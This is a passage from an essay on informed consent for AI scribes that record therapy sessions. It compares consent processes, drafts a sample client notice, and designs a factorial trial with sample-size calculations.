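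Telling people about a recording also has value when they can't fully assess the risk. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, agrees that consent has failed to protect privacy but thinks notice is worth keeping. A client who learns that an outside company receives the audio can ask what the company does with it, or alert someone who understands the contract better. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent*, an article on medical research, cites studies in which many people wanted to know they were in a trial even when researchers didn't need their consent, so telling them is a way of respecting them.

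Solove doesn't want to abandon consent either, because a government that overrode every poorly informed choice would leave people very few choices. In the 2024 article, Solove proposes "murky consent", under which a yes gives a company only weak and limited permission. The company would have to ask more carefully when the risk is higher, keep to uses that people would reasonably expect, put people's interests before its own, and avoid unreasonable risks. Many current laws let a company train AI on people's data if it adds a sentence to its privacy notice. That wouldn't be enough under Solove's approach if people wouldn't reasonably expect the training, and few therapy clients would expect it.

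### Choices for the client and rules for everyone

Barocas and Nissenbaum take medical research as their model. Before a volunteer sees a consent form, an ethics committee has judged the risks reasonable, so the signature isn't the only protection. Solove uses cars as a comparison, since buyers choose among models that must all meet the same safety standards. AI recording could work the same way, with clients deciding what only they can judge and a law settling the rest.

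| Matter | Who should settle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a session | The client | Only the client knows what they may want to say |
| Secondary use | The client, with "no" as the default | People disagree about it, and refusing costs them nothing |
| How long the vendor keeps the audio | A rule | Clients can't judge how likely a leak is |
| Sale of recordings | A rule against it | Clients gain nothing from a sale |
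| Security | A rule | Clients can't inspect a server |
| Care for people who refuse | A rule | Without it, the client's choice isn't free |

Secondary use is the hardest of these to decide how to handle. Clients are badly equipped to judge it, which is a reason for a ban like the one in the April version of California's SB 903. But some clients may want to help improve the tool, especially if it handles their accent badly. A separate question with "no" as the default lets them do so and still protects clients who ignore it.

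The retention rule needs some flexibility too. Ursin and Salloch (2026), in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, recommend keeping a transcript only if the patient agrees, and only for a limited "contestability window" in which people can check the note against it. The system would then delete the transcript by default. This resembles the review-and-delete period but requires the patient's agreement. Ursin and Salloch also report that patients immediately forget up to 80% of what doctors tell them, and remember much more with a recording or transcript. A retention limit should therefore cover the vendor's copy and leave clients free to keep their own.

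Rules on deletion and security protect even clients who never read the notice. But clients cannot see whether these rules are followed, so the rules will do little unless a regulator checks. Solove makes the same point about the duties in *Murky Consent*.

### Two steps, one request or a day's wait

Lawrence and colleagues recommend asking in two steps. The clinic would first send patients information digitally, and the clinician would confirm their consent just before the visit. Patients would have to opt in, and the request would be separate from the general treatment consent form. The information would cover what the tool can and can't do, privacy and security, the vendor's role and the limits on withdrawing. Patients might also agree to recording for some purposes, such as routine visits, but not for others, such as mental health assessments.

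The researchers based the proposal on interviews and a survey and didn't test it. Two of the clinicians they quote had suggested something very similar. Others disagreed with each other about timing. One thought that asking at any time other than when pressing the record button "feels sneaky somehow", while another called consent plus an explanation a waste of time when every second of a visit counts. One patient wanted the front desk to ask, so that nobody would feel pressure to say yes to the doctor.

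| | One spoken request | Two steps | Written consent 24 hours before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read | Seconds | Usually days | At least a day |
| Chance to ask questions | Brief | In the session | Only if the client contacts the clinic |
| Pressure when answering | The therapist is waiting | The therapist is waiting, unless the client can answer from home | Low, if the client signs at home |
| Reminder as recording starts | Yes | Yes | Not required |
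| Urgent first session | Can be recorded | Can be recorded after an explanation | Can't be recorded |

The two-step process combines much of what is useful in the other two, but a client who refused at home can still give in when the therapist asks again, as XY did. To prevent this, the therapist doesn't raise the subject again if the client says no in advance. If the client says yes or doesn't reply, the therapist asks in person and records only if the client agrees then.

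A 24-hour rule would still protect clients better in a crisis. Ursin and Salloch suggest documenting some moments, including a first crisis session, more sparsely or without immediate AI help. This protection is more targeted, because a therapist could leave the scribe off at those moments and nobody would have to wait a day before other sessions.

### A process for a therapy session

This draft process is for a clinic that already follows the rules in the table above. Two days before the first session the therapist wants to record, the clinic sends the client a notice like the one below, in which the company name and retention period are invented.

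> Your therapist would like to use software to record your sessions and draft the notes. The recording goes to a company called Example Notes, which deletes it after seven days. Your therapist checks the notes, and they stay in your record. You can say no. You will keep the same therapist and the same appointments, and your therapist will write the notes by hand. You can stop the recording at any time. If you change your mind later, we can delete any recording that still exists, but not the notes. The company will not use your recording to improve its product unless you agree to that separately.

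Those four paragraphs cover the five questions about AI recording that a client should be able to answer. Plain wording is hard to achieve. According to UC San Diego's *In the digital health era can we do better*, a research team working with a professional readability consultant lowered a consent form from a twelfth-grade reading level only to ninth grade, although ethics boards recommend sixth to eighth. The team concluded that plain language was necessary but not sufficient, so a clinic should try the notice on a few clients before using it.

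Two buttons of equal size appear under the notice, one for yes and one for no. At the start of the session, the therapist asks clients who haven't refused, "Would you like me to record today, or shall I take notes by hand?" This wording offers both options and gives the therapist no reason to argue for either. Gerke and Simon criticise the doctor in XY's story for asking whether XY had a specific concern, because that made XY justify a refusal. In Illinois, a new client who says yes would also need to confirm it in writing, which could mean pressing the yes button on a tablet.

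The therapist then asks one teach-back question, such as "Just to check that I explained it properly, who gets the recording apart from me?" If the client gets it wrong, the therapist corrects the mistake and asks again whether to record. At later sessions the therapist asks only for permission, but sends a new notice if the vendor's terms change.

Asking briefly each time has a precedent in American law on video rental records, which Solove describes. The law originally required a customer's consent each time a company disclosed what they had watched. Netflix lobbied for a change, and in 2012 Congress allowed one consent to last up to two years. The legal scholar William McGeveran objected that people who agree once may not think about the particular film they would rather keep private. Similarly, a client who agrees to a year of recordings may not think about the particular conversation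 they would rather keep private.

A small light that both people can see stays lit while the microphone is on. The software has to control it, because a light that the therapist switches on by hand is no better evidence than a standard sentence in a chart. The client also has a stop button, and pressing it brings up the option to delete everything recorded so far. Most clients will probably never press it, but those who change their minds partway through, as some Toronto patients did, could stop the recording without interrupting.

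Clients answer the question about secondary use through the portal after the session, when they know what they said. The therapist doesn't see the answer, so clients can refuse without disappointing anyone.

| Part of the process | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Plain notice with the main facts | Evidence from sterilisation and research forms, though gains were often small |
| Notice sent early | Judgement; early notices are easy to ignore or forget |
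| Answering from home | Indirect evidence that people find it hard to refuse in person |
| Spoken question as recording starts | Indirect evidence from app notices and sellers' spoken reminders |
| One teach-back question | Evidence from operations and medical research, where teach-back covered more points |
| Recording light | Judgement |
| Client's stop button | Judgement |
| "No" as the default for secondary use | Evidence that defaults change answers; judgement that "no" is the better one |

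The light could do harm if it makes clients more guarded. Ursin and Salloch recommend clearer signals in the room for particularly vulnerable patients, but they cite no test of whether signals help. Several clients in the trial of care after self-harm forgot about the recording, which a light would prevent. The reminder would protect clients who would otherwise say too much, but it may distract those who were comfortable.

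### A trial that tests the parts separately

A factorial trial varies several parts of the process independently, so researchers can estimate the effect of each from the same group of people. If a trial only compared the whole process with a clinic's current practice, lawmakers wouldn't know which part to require, even if clients understood more.

| Part | Simpler version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
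| Timing | Notice on arrival | Notice at least 24 hours earlier, which the client can answer from home |
| Format | Notice and spoken question | The same, plus one teach-back question |
| Withdrawal | "You can withdraw at any time" | Explanation of what deletion leaves behind, plus a delete button on the portal |

Testing two versions of each of three parts gives eight combinations. Every client gets a written notice, and those who agree confirm it in writing, so the trial could run even in Illinois. The light, the stop button and the default for secondary use stay the same for everyone.

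A computer can randomly assign timing and withdrawal rules to each client. For format, researchers should assign each therapist one format to use with every client, because a therapist who has learned to use teach-back can't easily stop using it with some clients.

Right after deciding, and before any recording starts, all clients answer the five questions on a tablet, including those who refuse recording. To pass, a client must answer at least four correctly, including the one about the right to refuse. The researchers set this pass mark in advance and also report the results for each question separately. Clients given the vague sentence on withdrawal can't know what deletion leaves behind, so if the other group scored higher on that question, it would show only that they had taken in the extra sentence. The test questions need different wording from the teach-back question.

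After the test, the researchers correct each client's mistakes and ask again whether they may record. Clients who switch from yes to no had agreed by mistake, and those who switch from no to yes had refused by mistake, which are the two kinds of wrong outcome in the invented clinic. The measure is imperfect because some people will stick to their first answer to be consistent, and others will take the second question as a hint to change it.

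### How many clients the trial needs

Suppose half the clients pass with the simpler version of a part, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60% with the fuller version. They want an 80% chance of detecting a rise that size if it exists (the trial's power) and accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none (the significance level). The number of clients needed in each group is

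(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle term measures how much pass-or-fail results vary by chance, and the last term is the squared difference between the two pass rates.

This assumes that clients' results are independent of each other. But clients of the same therapist hear the same explanation, so twenty of them provide less information than twenty clients of different therapists. The intraclass correlation measures how similar the results of one therapist's clients are, and a value of 0.02 means that 2% of the variation in results is between therapists. With that value and 20 clients per therapist, researchers have to multiply the 385 clients per format by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.02, or 1.38, which gives about 530. Rounding up to whole caseloads gives 27 therapists per format, or 54 therapists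 and 1,080 clients in total.

All 1,080 clients also count towards the timing and withdrawal comparisons, with about half receiving each version. Three separate trials would need about 2,620 clients: 1,080 for format and 770 each for timing and withdrawal, which vary among clients of the same therapist.

The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions.

| Pass rate to detect | Intraclass correlation | Clients per group |
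|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0 | 385 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.02 | About 530 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.05 | About 750 |
| 50% to 55% | 0.02 | About 2,150 |

A ten-point rise is plausible for teach-back but may be too much to expect from timing, so a trial of 1,080 clients could miss a small benefit of early notice. A pilot with a few therapists would help estimate the intraclass correlation, which nobody seems to have measured for this kind of test.

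It would also be hard to tell from the trial whether the effect of one part depends on another. Early notice might help only clients who also get a teach-back question, for example. Detecting a ten-point difference between the effect of early notice with teach-back and its effect without teach-back would take about four times as many clients as detecting a ten-point effect of one part alone. With three comparisons, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck rises from 5% to about 14%, so the researchers should either name the most important comparison beforehand or recruit more people.

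### Consent to a trial of consent

Clients who know they will be tested will read the notice more carefully than they normally would. But researchers can't simply enrol them without asking. *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?*, an article on trials that assign whole groups to a treatment, bases the duty to ask on respect for people's own choices. An ethics committee might let researchers ask clients beforehand to join a study of how clinics explain recording, without mentioning the test. The researchers would explain everything afterwards and delete the answers of anyone who objected.

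Tests of a consent process should measure more than understanding. *Patient priorities for fulfilling the principle of respect in research* recommends also judging changes to consent by whether people feel respected. An anonymous survey a few weeks later could measure this and whether clients felt free to refuse, since the filmed patients in Bedford were more candid by post than at the practice.

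The researchers should also time each version. Ella Corren, a legal scholar at Berkeley, wants regulators to count the burden that consent requests place on individuals, just as they count the burden of regulation on companies. For a therapy client, that burden includes the session time that the notice, the question and the teach-back take up.
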